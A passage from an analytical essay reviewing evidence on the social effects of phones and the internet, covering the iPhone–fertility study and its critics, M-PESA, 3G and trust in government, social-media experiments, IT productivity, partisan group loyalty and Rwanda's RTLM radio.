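This is good evidence that something widespread changed teenage life at about that time, and that national policies and the recession were not the main cause. It is weaker evidence that phones were responsible. The iPhone reached nearly all the rich countries in 2007 or 2008, so anything else that spread through them in those years would fit the timing of the change in births equally well. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also compare American counties where rough terrain made networks costly to build with counties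 on easier ground, and find that better coverage lowered teenage births. This method works only if terrain did not affect births in any other way.

They date the tipping point to 2006–2007 because the share of American teenagers with any mobile phone rose from 45 per cent in late 2004 to 63 per cent in autumn 2006. Most of those phones could do little more than call and text, and all of them predate the iPhone. In this account, the iPhone sped up a change that had already begun.

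### The iPhone's years on a single network

Myers and Hooper make a more specific claim, which drew headlines around the world in June 2026. From 29 June 2007 until 10 February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on the AT&T network, and AT&T's mobile broadband did not reach everywhere. The researchers compared births in 914 "treated" counties, where this broadband covered more than 90 per cent of people, with births in 1,399 "control" counties, where it covered less than 10 per cent. They left out the 794 counties in between. Since pregnancy takes nine months, they counted 2008 as the first year the iPhone could have affected births.

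Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0 per cent in the treated counties and 13.8 per cent in the control counties. That gap alone is weak evidence of an effect, because 66 per cent of people in the average treated county lived in urban areas, compared with 28 per cent in the average control county. Myers and Hooper corrected for this difference in two ways.

One method, an entropy-balanced Poisson event study, gives more weight to control counties that resemble the treated ones. Among counties similar in region and urbanisation, the weights equalise the Black, Hispanic and urban shares of the population and the Republican vote between treated and control counties. The researchers tracked how far births in the treated and control counties diverged after 2007, adjusting for unemployment, poverty, incomes and house prices. The other method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights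 the control counties so that their births run parallel to those in the treated counties before the iPhone. The researchers attribute any later divergence to the phone.

| Mother's age | Change in births, matching county characteristics | Change in births, matching earlier trends |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
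| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% |

For young women, the trend-matching estimates are about twice as large. Births to young women in the treated counties had begun to fall in 2006, a year before the iPhone went on sale. Matching on trends treats this early decline as part of what would have happened anyway, which changes the baseline and enlarges the estimated effect. Myers and Hooper prefer these larger estimates. They found no effect on Black women, which they admit is hard to reconcile with a general explanation based on smartphones.

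To get from these percentages to the national figure, they calculated how many births each county would have had with no AT&T coverage. The general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15–44) fell by 6.2 between 2007 and 2011. They attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that fall, or 33–52 per cent, to the iPhone. The estimate covers only those four years, so it doesn't explain why American fertility went on falling until 2024.

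### The placebo tests

Myers and Hooper checked their methods by pretending that the iPhone had arrived in 2003, 2004, 2005 or 2006, when they should have found no effect. The false dates produced effects near zero for young women with trend matching, but not with matching on county characteristics. In five of the six age groups, at least one false date gave a larger effect than the real first year did.

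The two researchers also repeated the trend-matching analysis on counties served by Verizon or Sprint but not AT&T. Neither company sold an iPhone before 2011 or an Android phone before late 2009, so their coverage should not have affected births in 2008 and 2009. The analysis found no effect for either company at ages 15–19. At ages 20–24 it found none for Verizon, but Sprint's coverage was associated with a statistically significant fall in births of about 3 per cent. The researchers nevertheless call these tests null in the paper's abstract, and one of them, defending the work in the University of Chicago's ProMarket, wrote that the rivals' coverage "did nothing to births".

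The failures at older ages weaken the headline estimate more. Verizon's coverage was associated with falls of roughly 3 to 5 per cent at ages 25–39, at least as large as the effects attributed to the iPhone at those ages. Myers and Hooper respond by basing their central claims on women aged 15–24, but the 33–52 per cent figure combines all six age groups. For women aged 15–29, their estimate is 20–35 per cent.

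The paper's best supporting result concerns 2011, the first year in which births should have reflected a full year of exposure to Android phones. Births at ages 15–24 fell by nearly 8 per cent in the counties with Sprint coverage. Verizon's counties had a smaller fall among teenagers, which could be due to chance, and no fall at ages 20–24.

### Cities, the recession and 77 counties

AT&T built its network where it expected customers. In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026) argues that the study is therefore not a natural experiment, because in a natural experiment chance or an accident of policy decides who is exposed. Median household income averaged $74,000 in the treated counties and $56,300 in the controls. Counties that differ this much in wealth and urbanisation probably differ in many ways that nobody adjusted for.

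The recession is the most obvious threat to the births result, because it began six months after the iPhone went on sale and the housing crash hit cities hardest. In ProMarket, the researchers reply that births kept falling after the recession ended. That is a fair reply to anyone who blames the recession for the whole decline since 2007, but it doesn't help much with 2008–2011, the only years the study covers. Myers and Hooper do control for local economic conditions, and their results for young women hold up with and without those controls. Dowd worries that the same rise in unemployment might affect births differently in a rich city and a poor rural county. The false-date tests cannot settle this because they use only years before the recession. Dowd suggests testing whether AT&T coverage also predicts things an iPhone could not cause, such as foreclosures. If it does, the births result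 probably reflects the recession's effects.

Few rural counties resemble a typical treated county, so matching on characteristics gives very heavy weight to those that do. As a result, the 1,399 control counties provide about as much information as 77 equally weighted ones. The economics blog post *my take on that iphone fertility paper* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026) lists local changes that could distort comparisons with so small a group, including a slowdown in Hispanic immigration. Trend matching avoids this problem, but it relies on only a few years of fairly flat birth rates, and Dowd points out that many unsuitable counties could look like good matches over so short a period.

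### Whether so few iPhones could do so much

In May 2011 a Pew survey found that 12.0 per cent of women and 13.1 per cent of men aged 20–24 owned an iPhone. If the phone affected only its owners, a drop of 3.2 to 6.6 per cent in all births at those ages would mean that owners' births fell by roughly 25 to 55 per cent. Ownership was somewhat higher in the treated counties, because almost nobody outside AT&T's territory had an iPhone. Myers and Hooper estimate it at 14.0 per cent for women and 15.2 per cent for men, which lowers the implied fall in owners' births to between 21 and 47 per cent.

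Even that is generous to the study, because every baby born in the study period had been conceived by May 2011. Tyler Cowen's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports that only 1.6 per cent of American adults had an iPhone in 2008, 3.6 per cent in 2009 and 5.5 per cent in 2010. Yet when Myers and Hooper looked only at births in 2008 and 2009, they already found a fall of about 4 per cent at ages 20–24 and 6 per cent at 15–19. Those babies were conceived between spring 2007 and spring 2009. Even if young adults in covered counties were twice as likely as other adults to own an iPhone in 2008, their births would have fallen by less than 4 per cent had every owner stopped having children.

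Myers and Hooper reply that phones can also affect people who don't own one. If some friends stay at home with their phones, the party never happens, and two people without iPhones never meet. They roughly calculate that if people paired up at random, about 27 per cent of couples aged 20–24 would include at least one iPhone owner. Births in 2011 were lower by 3.7 or 10.1 per cent, depending on the method, so births to those couples would have had to fall by 14 or 37 per cent. Assuming random pairing makes the required falls smaller, though. If owners mostly paired with other owners, only about 15 per cent of couples would be affected, and their births would have had to fall by 25 or 67 per cent.

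Network effects could plausibly close the gap for the smaller estimate. Suppose owning an iPhone cut a person's births by 20 per cent, a large effect. Owners were about 15 per cent of the group, so they would account for 3 percentage points of the fall. For the smaller estimate to hold, other people's phones must also have cut births among people without iPhones by just under 1 per cent. For the larger estimate, which Myers and Hooper prefer, that cut must have been 8 per cent, and most of the iPhone's effect would have fallen on people who did not own one.

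Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's tipping model does not justify the larger estimate. In the model, a group can tip while ownership is low, but almost everyone then gets the phone. In 2011, about 85 per cent of young adults in the treated counties still had no iPhone. If ordinary mobiles had caused the tipping instead, groups in many control counties would have tipped too, since other carriers served most of those counties.

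The early iPhone also offered little that could replace time spent with friends in person. It had no app store until July 2008, its first network was too slow for video, and Instagram appeared only in October 2010. National surveys also suggest that phones did not displace in-person contact, at least among teenagers. The share of women aged 15–19 who had had sex in the past month was 24 per cent in 2002 and 25 per cent in 2017–2019, while the share who used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84 to 94 per cent. Phones may have contributed to that rise by making information easier to find, which Myers and Hooper list as a possible channel, but teenagers could already look up contraception on a computer.

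The iPhone may have had a small effect on births among young women by 2011, but the claim that it caused a third to a half of the national decline is not believable on this evidence. The study provides almost no evidence about the following decade, when nearly everyone got a smartphone and the phones became far more absorbing. Most of the change in daily life that people attribute to phones happened in those years, and by then no large areas without smartphones were left for comparison.

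### Phones everywhere, harms in some places

The economist Arpit Gupta coined the phrase "smartphone theory of everything" for the habit of blaming phones, the internet and social media for nearly every modern problem. Thompson, who set out to test the theory, started from the observation that many of the harms blamed on phones are not as widespread as phones themselves. Happiness among the young has fallen most in rich English-speaking countries, while in central and eastern Europe it has risen sharply at every age. Emergency visits for suicide attempts soared among young women across the English-speaking world, yet the suicide rate at ages 15–19 fell in most European countries over the past decade. Americans' hostility to the opposing party began to climb in the 1990s, well before anyone had a smartphone.

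Thompson concludes that phones make young people unhappier in combination with local conditions. Possible conditions include strong individualism, increasingly negative news, constant talk about anxiety online, and doctors who diagnose anxiety and attention disorders more readily than they used to. This is plausible, since cars are also everywhere and kill far more people in some countries than in others. But Thompson chose these factors after seeing which countries had done badly, so the explanation still needs testing, for example by tracking whether young people elsewhere become unhappier as their news and doctors come to resemble America's. Looser diagnosis also differs from the other factors because it can raise the number of recorded cases even if nobody feels any worse.

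The fall in teenage births points to a global cause much more strongly than teenage unhappiness does, because births fell faster after 2007 in dozens of very different countries. If smartphones led teenagers everywhere to spend less time together in person, they could have lowered births everywhere but made teenagers miserable only in some countries, because what teenagers did with the extra time and what they read on their phones would differ from country to country.

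Averages can also hide large differences between people in the same country. Thompson's earlier version of the essay, *Against the Smartphone Theory of Everything* in The Argument, compares phones to alcohol, which is fun for many people and dangerous for some. Instagram's research in 2020 concluded that the app made body image problems worse for a third of the teenage girls who already had them. A study of all users could easily miss an effect like that.

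### Sending money by phone

Some of the best evidence on phones concerns the benefits of M-PESA, a service for sending money by phone. The Kenyan operator Safaricom launched it in March 2007, three months before the iPhone went on sale. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and sends the balance by text message to a relative, who collects the cash from another agent. Before M-PESA, a worker in Nairobi who wanted to send money to parents in a village had to take it there or trust a bus driver to deliver it.

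The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri followed Kenyan households over several years. Their *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (2014) found that when illness, job loss or a bad harvest struck, households without M-PESA cut their consumption by about 7 per cent, while those that used it did not have to cut back. Users received more money from more people when they were in trouble. Their *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016) compared places where the number of M-PESA agents had grown quickly with places where it had grown slowly. It estimated that M-PESA lifted 194,000 households, 2 per cent of Kenya's total, out of poverty and helped 185,000 women move from farming into business.

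M-PESA agents choose where to open, much as AT&T chose where to build, so the poverty estimate deserves some of the same suspicion as the births estimate. But researchers could see money reaching the households that needed it, whereas nobody has observed iPhones reducing the number of parties, the proposed explanation for the effect on births. M-PESA also worked on the cheapest handsets, without apps or an internet connection, so the credit belongs to mobile phones rather than smartphones.

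## How the internet and its platforms changed politics and the economy

M-PESA ran on text messages, but most of the political effects that people blame on phones needed a connection fast enough for video and social media, which third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to offer. The mobile internet brought two powers that arguments about social media often fail to distinguish. One is cheap reach, since anyone with a phone can now address millions of people without owning a newspaper or a television station. The other is selection, because a platform's software determines which posts each user sees first. Each can exist without the other. E-mail gives people cheap reach with little selection, while a newspaper editor in 1950 did a lot of selecting for readers who had no cheap way to reach one another.

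### Mobile internet and confidence in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019) provide much of the best evidence on the political effects of low-cost mass communication in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*. They combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with data on the spread of 3G. They divided the countries into 2,232 regions and checked whether confidence in the national government fell further where coverage grew faster. Comparing changes instead of levels removes fixed differences between regions, such as those between a capital city and a mountain district.

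Over the decade, 39 per cent of people in the average region gained access to mobile internet. As a result, the share who had confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent. The share who thought the government corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent. If the effect is proportional to coverage, going from no 3G to full coverage would lower confidence by about 6 points.

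Phone companies choose where to build, a problem that also weakened the iPhone study. Guriev and colleagues handle it better than Myers and Hooper did. Confidence did not start falling before 3G arrived. Lightning causes power surges that make networks expensive to run, so regions with frequent strikes tended to get 3G later. Using lightning to predict coverage gave the same result. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can see for themselves, did not change. The older 2G networks, which carried texts and very little internet, did not reduce approval of governments.

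The effect depended on what people could read. 3G did not lower confidence where the state censored the internet. It lowered confidence most where the state controlled newspapers and television but did not censor the internet. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval. Real corruption scandals also raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G. This suggests that many people lost confidence because they learned something true. The researchers could not test how much false stories contributed, though they describe how supporters of Jair Bolsonaro spread them through WhatsApp during Brazil's 2018 election.

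In Europe, the loss of confidence carried over into voting. Guriev and colleagues examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, over a period when coverage in the average region rose from 37 to 90 per cent of the population. The increase in coverage reduced governing parties' share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while the Greens and other non-populist opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only been learning about corruption, any opposition party should have benefited. Perhaps reaching voters cheaply helps most when established media ignore a party, but that should have helped many Green parties too. The researchers leave open why only populists gained.

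### Different effects in democracies and autocracies

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) reviews 496 articles on digital media and politics. Only 24 of them could separate cause from correlation. Most of the others could show only correlations, for example that heavy users of social media trust politicians less, which might just mean that distrustful people spend more time online. The findings of the 24 causal articles mostly matched the rest. Digital media increased political participation and knowledge, but also increased polarisation and support for populists and reduced trust.

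The benefits appeared mostly in the emerging democracies of South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harms mostly in Europe and the United States. This is partly because the same effect can be harmful in one place and beneficial in another. A fall in trust can weaken a democracy, but it may also be the first step towards removing an autocrat. In Malaysia, for instance, the spread of fast internet helped to end a ruling coalition's forty-year hold on power. In Russia, social media increased hate crimes, but only where nationalist feeling was already strong. The increase was largest for attacks with several perpetrators, which suggests that the ease of reaching people online helped the attackers to organise.

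The review counts how many effects go in each direction but not how large they are, so a hundred trivial effects would look the same as a hundred large ones. It may also overstate the benefits to democracy. Among results on participation, knowledge and similar outcomes, 76 per cent of those from studies without open data were positive for democracy, compared with 58 per cent of those from studies that shared their data. The contrast between regimes is also uncertain, because researchers have done few studies in authoritarian countries.

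### Paying people to leave Facebook

Someone who deactivates a social media account loses both reach and selection. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with about 1,700 Americans, paying a random group to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of that time watching television alone and some with friends and family. They became somewhat happier, less polarised and less well informed about the news.

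A much larger experiment followed before the 2020 presidential election. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 per cent of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one, so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied data and some of the researchers but could not block any results.

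The Argument's claim that people in both experiments came back knowing less is only partly true of the second. Leaving Instagram had no clear effect on knowledge. Leaving Facebook made people worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. But their scores on an overall index of political knowledge did not fall significantly, partly because they may also have become a little better at rejecting false stories. Fewer of them believed, for example, that millions of ballots in the election were fraudulent.

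The effects on polarisation were small or absent. In 2018, leaving Facebook brought people's views on policy closer together by 0.10 standard deviations. Their dislike of the other party's supporters and politicians, known as affective polarisation, fell by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. In 2020, leaving either platform reduced affective polarisation by 0.03, again not statistically significantly, and views on policy did not change. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so even the largest fall consistent with the 2020 data would undo only about three years of growth.

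A small effect on attitudes can still matter in an election. In 2020, three states had winning margins of less than one percentage point. People who left Facebook that year reported fewer votes for Donald Trump, on balance, than those who stayed, a difference worth 1.16 percentage points of the two-party vote. This difference narrowly missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance, so it may be noise.

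### Changing what the feed shows

To study selection alone, researchers have to change the feed and leave the account in place. That usually requires the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a way to do it without X's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version published in *Science*, November 2025).

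Researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. It sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and hostility to the other party. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. Over the next week, it moved posts expressing at least four of the attitudes far down some participants' feeds and put extra posts of this kind near the top of others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

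Participants who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts, which took a week, with about three years of change in American attitudes, though the comparison partly reflects how little attitudes change in a year. The margin of error for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The result is still notable because most participants noticed no difference in their feed, and they did not use X measurably less.

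Turning off a ranking algorithm has usually had no political effect. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, those users' attitudes did not change. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) shows why that result can mislead. The study assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so some had to switch from their usual feed.

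Turning on the feed's algorithm moved users' political views to the right, but turning it off did not change them. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm changed people's views earlier.

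However, the two groups differed. X made the algorithmic feed the default, so most of the 24 per cent who began on the chronological feed had chosen to avoid the algorithm, and they may have reacted to it unusually strongly. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

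### Echo chambers without a complex algorithm

If ranking software caused people to sort themselves into like-minded groups, a platform with hardly any ranking should have fewer such groups. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* by building a simulated platform. Its 500 users were language-model agents with the age, income, religion and party of real respondents to an American election survey. They could post, repost and follow one another. Half of each feed came from accounts the agent followed, and half from strangers' posts, with popular ones more likely to appear.

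The agents formed echo chambers even without a complex recommendation algorithm. About 92 per cent of links joined agents on the same political side. A tenth of the agents had at least three quarters of all followers, and more partisan agents attracted slightly more attention. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies in more extreme forms than a real company would accept. A chronological feed cut the most popular agent's followers from about 203 to 56, but partisan sorting stayed the same and partisan agents gained a larger advantage. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced sorting the most, but about 87 per cent of links still joined agents on the same side.

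The simulation shows that a preference for like-minded company is enough to produce echo chambers, but not that they formed this way on Facebook or X. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about partisan Americans, and the agents may behave like caricatures of them. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), researchers, some of them at Meta, compared 13,835 such agents with people in a similar experiment. Adding news to the feed made both groups engage with news more, and the increases were similar relative to the amount of news added. This is some evidence that agents react to posts as people do, but it doesn't test how they choose whom to follow.

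### What experiments on individuals miss

All the experiments with real users compare people who live in the same society, so they cannot measure effects that reach everyone equally. Suppose platforms had raised hostility between parties by 10 points, with 2 coming from each person's own feed and 8 from newspapers, broadcasters and candidates who became angrier as they competed for attention online. Leaving Facebook would remove only the 2 points from a person's own feed. The other 8 would affect people who left and people who stayed equally, so an experiment comparing them would measure an effect of 2.

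Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that removing a platform altogether could change how people get information and what the media cover. The effect on knowledge could even reverse. A reader's comment under the essay in The Argument points out that phones and social media may have helped put local newspapers out of business. If so, people who log off know less partly because the paper they would have read has closed, and they might have known more if nobody in their town had ever joined Facebook.

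The 3G study captures more of these wider effects because everyone in a region could get mobile internet at about the same time and then talk about what they had seen. But it misses effects that reach regions both with and without 3G, such as those of a national newspaper or party leader adapting to social media, because comparing the regions cancels them out. Comparing whole countries would include these effects, but there are few countries and they differ in too many other ways. The internet's total effect on politics is therefore probably larger than these studies measure, though none of them can show by how much.

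### Information technology and productivity

Economists use growth accounting to work out how much a technology adds to economic growth. They take the growth of output per hour worked and subtract the parts due to better equipment and more skilled workers, each weighted by its share of income. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity, which Reed College's *Case of the Day* describes as a residual. It includes better methods, inventions and anything else that nobody measured.

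In these accounts, information technology adds to growth through its use and through productivity gains in the industries that make it. Suppose computers and software earn 5 per cent of national income, and the amount of them per hour worked grows by 15 per cent a year. Their use then adds 0.75 percentage points to annual growth. If the industries that make them also produce 5 per cent of output and become 15 per cent more productive each year, that adds another 0.75 points, for a total of 1.5.

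The numbers in the example are invented, but the total is close to growth-accounting estimates for the United States between 1995 and 2004. Output per hour in American business grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in that period, and information technology contributed about half of that growth. Over nine years, an extra 1.5 percentage points a year makes output per hour about 14 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The internet produced only part of this gain, since the estimates also include chips, spreadsheets and stock-control systems.

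The boost then faded. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that information technology still contributed significantly to productivity growth after 2004, but less than before. The Washington think tank ITIF (2016) reports a higher estimate by David Byrne and Carol Corrado of 1.4 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2014. Productivity in the whole economy grew by about half a percent a year between 2010 and 2015. The two periods differ, but if technology's contribution stayed near 1.4 points, everything else combined must have lowered productivity. These estimates also depend on how statisticians adjust for quality. If this year's laptop costs the same as last year's but works twice as fast, they have to decide how much more the buyer got.

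Growth accounting may also give technology too little credit. When a supermarket chain uses computers to reorganise its deliveries, much of the gain shows up as higher productivity in retailing, not as a contribution from information technology. *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar US Economic Growth* (Jorgenson, 2015) found that the industries producing the technology accounted for an outsized share of productivity gains after the Second World War. Even so, most American growth came from adding workers and familiar kinds of equipment.

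Facebook launched in 2004 and the iPhone in 2007, so social platforms and smartphones spread just as the productivity boost was ending.

### The value of services nobody pays for

Productivity statistics leave out most of the benefit that users get from a free service. A web search that saves someone a trip to the library adds almost nothing to measured output. Economists try to measure this benefit by asking people how much they would want to be paid to go without the service, as they did with TikTok.

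When Erik Brynjolfsson and two fellow economists surveyed Americans in 2017, the median respondent wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. The figure was about $8,400 for e-mail, $3,600 for online maps and only $320 for social media. The choice about search was hypothetical, so respondents could name a high price without consequence, and few of them could have paid $17,500 a year to keep it.

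As with TikTok, the price people put on a social service partly reflects the disadvantage of being left out while everyone else stays. Habit may raise the price further. After four weeks away from Facebook, participants in the 2018 experiment valued it less than before. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual methods may overstate what users gain.

### "As big as the internet" in numbers

The columnist Parmy Olson recommends the internet rather than the steam engine as the one historical parallel for AI. The evidence on the internet gives several standards that AI would have to meet.

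| Measure | Size of the effect | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in national government | Down 2.5 points over a decade of 3G expansion | Omits changes that affected a whole country at once |
| Vote for governing parties in Europe | Down 4.7 points over a similar period | Omits changes that affected a whole country at once |
| Warmth towards the other party | About 2 degrees out of 100 after a week with a different feed | Omits the effect of other people's feeds |
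| American output per hour | Up about 1.5 points a year, 1995–2004 | Covers all information technology and omits most free services |
| A year without search engines | About $17,500 per person | Hypothetical, and assumes everyone else keeps them |

AI could raise productivity as much as information technology did in its best years and still fall far short of the 20–30 per cent annual growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Early figures could also understate AI's eventual effect. Businesses bought computers for decades before 1995, but for much of that time computers were too small a share of their equipment to add much to growth.

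The political standard is harder to apply. An AI system that made people two degrees warmer or colder towards the other party would have as large an effect as reordering the feed on X did, but that alone would not match the effect of the internet, which also let parties and protesters reach people who had never heard from them before.

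## How group identity shapes what technologies do

In Russia, social media increased hate crimes only where nationalist feeling was already strong. Some people conclude from findings like this that group loyalty matters more than any technology, since a new medium seems only to give people another way to act on loyalties they already have. Psychologists have shown how easily such loyalties form and how much they can change people's views of a policy.

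### Overestimators and underestimators

Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* describes the first test, with 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol. The boys guessed the number of dots on a screen, and the researchers told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another test, 48 boys chose between paintings and were told that they belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group". The researchers assigned all these labels at random, and no boy knew who else had the same label.

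Each boy then divided money between two other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. A typical set of choices ranged from 19 points for a member of his own group and 25 for an outsider to 7 for the member of his own group and 1 for the outsider. The first option gave his own group the most money, but the boys tended to give up some of it to put their group ahead of the other. Psychologists call this favouritism the minimal group effect because it occurs without shared history, contact or conflict of interest.

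Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas review the work since then in *Minimal Group Effect*. A 2017 meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton found that favouritism grows when people believe they chose their group or share its fate, and shrinks when researchers emphasise equality. Most participants in these studies have been white, middle-class university students in rich countries. A 2025 study found the effect in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied.

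One criticism is that the boys were also receiving money from one another, so they may have favoured their own group because they reasonably expected its members to do the same. In 1993 David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues paid some participants a fixed sum, so that nobody could return a favour, and the favouritism largely disappeared.

According to Tajfel's colleague Michael Billig, the research was meant to help explain how genocide is possible. Tajfel was a Polish Jew who had lost many relatives and friends in the war. The experiments explain only a little of this, because giving a stranger slightly less money is very different from hurting him. Some later studies found that people discriminate less when they hand out fines instead of rewards, though others found no difference.

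The results are also weaker evidence against technology's influence than they may seem. If a meaningless label can produce favouritism within an hour, anything that sorts and labels people might create new loyalties, and sorting people is a large part of what internet platforms do.

### A party's name on a welfare plan

People are much more loyal to political parties than to painters. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how far that loyalty outweighs the content of a policy. He picked 79 students with strong views on welfare and showed them a fake newspaper report about a new welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps and a guaranteed job at the end. The harsh version paid $250 a month for eighteen months and offered little else. Both were more extreme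 than nearly any real American programme.

Some students read in the report that 95 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans in Congress supported the plan, and others read the reverse. The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Students and the party backing the plan | Harsh plan | Generous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 5.22 |
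| Liberals, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 3.75 |
| Conservatives, Republicans in favour | 4.86 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, Democrats in favour | 3.00 | 2.38 |

Liberal students liked a harsh plan from their own party much better than a generous one from the other party, while conservative students liked a generous plan from their own party much better than a harsh one from the other. The students did not notice their party's influence on them. When asked what had shaped their opinion, they rated the influence of the plan's details at 5.71 out of 7 and the influence of a typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.25.

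Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result. In a later experiment, conservative students saw both plans side by side. Those who knew which party backed each plan remembered about as many details as those who didn't (9.8 and 10.1). Yet they preferred the generous plan when Republicans supported it. Liberals who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as other liberals did.

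These were small experiments on students whom Cohen had chosen for their partisanship. The reports also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, so some students may have responded to the arguments. When Cohen removed the quotations, liberals who read that Democrats opposed the generous plan rated it 4.07, while those who read nothing about the parties rated it 5.20. The party's position alone lowered the rating by about a point, but it did not turn the average liberal against the plan. Cohen expected party influence to be weak on issues such as abortion, where people already know what is at stake.

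Larger experiments found that party and content both matter. The political scientist Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Switching both parties from opposition to support raised approval by 12 to 22 per cent, while changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties changed it by 5 to 12 per cent. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party, but urging them to think harder did not. This fits Cohen's finding that the students were already thinking.

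Voters also follow their parties outside the laboratory. When Danish voters' own party suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues, their opinions quickly shifted the same way, even when this contradicted their earlier views.

### The case for loyalty as the stronger force

Someone who thinks that group identity outweighs technology can argue from two premises:

1. People take many of their beliefs from their group.
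2. New media mostly carry loyalties that people already have.

It would follow that the loyalties, and not the media, decide how things turn out.

Cohen's experiments support the claim that people take beliefs from their group, at least when a policy is unfamiliar and the party has a known position. But the students learned that position from a newspaper report. Liberals who read about the plans without any mention of parties preferred the generous one, as their own views would suggest. A group can influence its members only if they know its position, so a medium that lets them hear it sooner or more often may strengthen the group's influence. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether media only transmit existing loyalties. The best test is a place where people had similar loyalties but only some could receive a new medium.

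### Hate radio in Rwanda

From April to July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Hutu hard-liners had launched a radio station, RTLM, the previous summer, and its music, gossip and phone-in shows quickly made it the most popular in the country. Once the killing began, RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made it clear that the government would not punish those who took part.

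*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence in the genocide the radio station RTLM caused. RTLM had only two transmitters, and a hill could block the signal to one village while another nearby heard the station clearly. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people local courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes. He compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for altitude, terrain and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from which hills happened to stand between a village and the transmitter.

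A village with full reception had 62 to 69 per cent more prosecutions than one with none. The effect on the whole country was much smaller because the signal covered only about a fifth of the average village. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 510,000 prosecutions, or 10 per cent, to the station. The share was 29 per cent for members of organised militias and 6.5 per cent for people who acted outside them.

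Most of the effect on militias came from radio reception in villages within ten kilometres of the one where the prosecutions took place. Reception in the village itself accounts for about 6,000 of the extra militia members, and reception in neighbouring villages for about 16,000. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the radio won over a few local leaders and young toughs, who then went from place to place recruiting others face to face. However, the spillover estimate has a wide margin of error, so the 29 per cent figure is much less certain than it looks.

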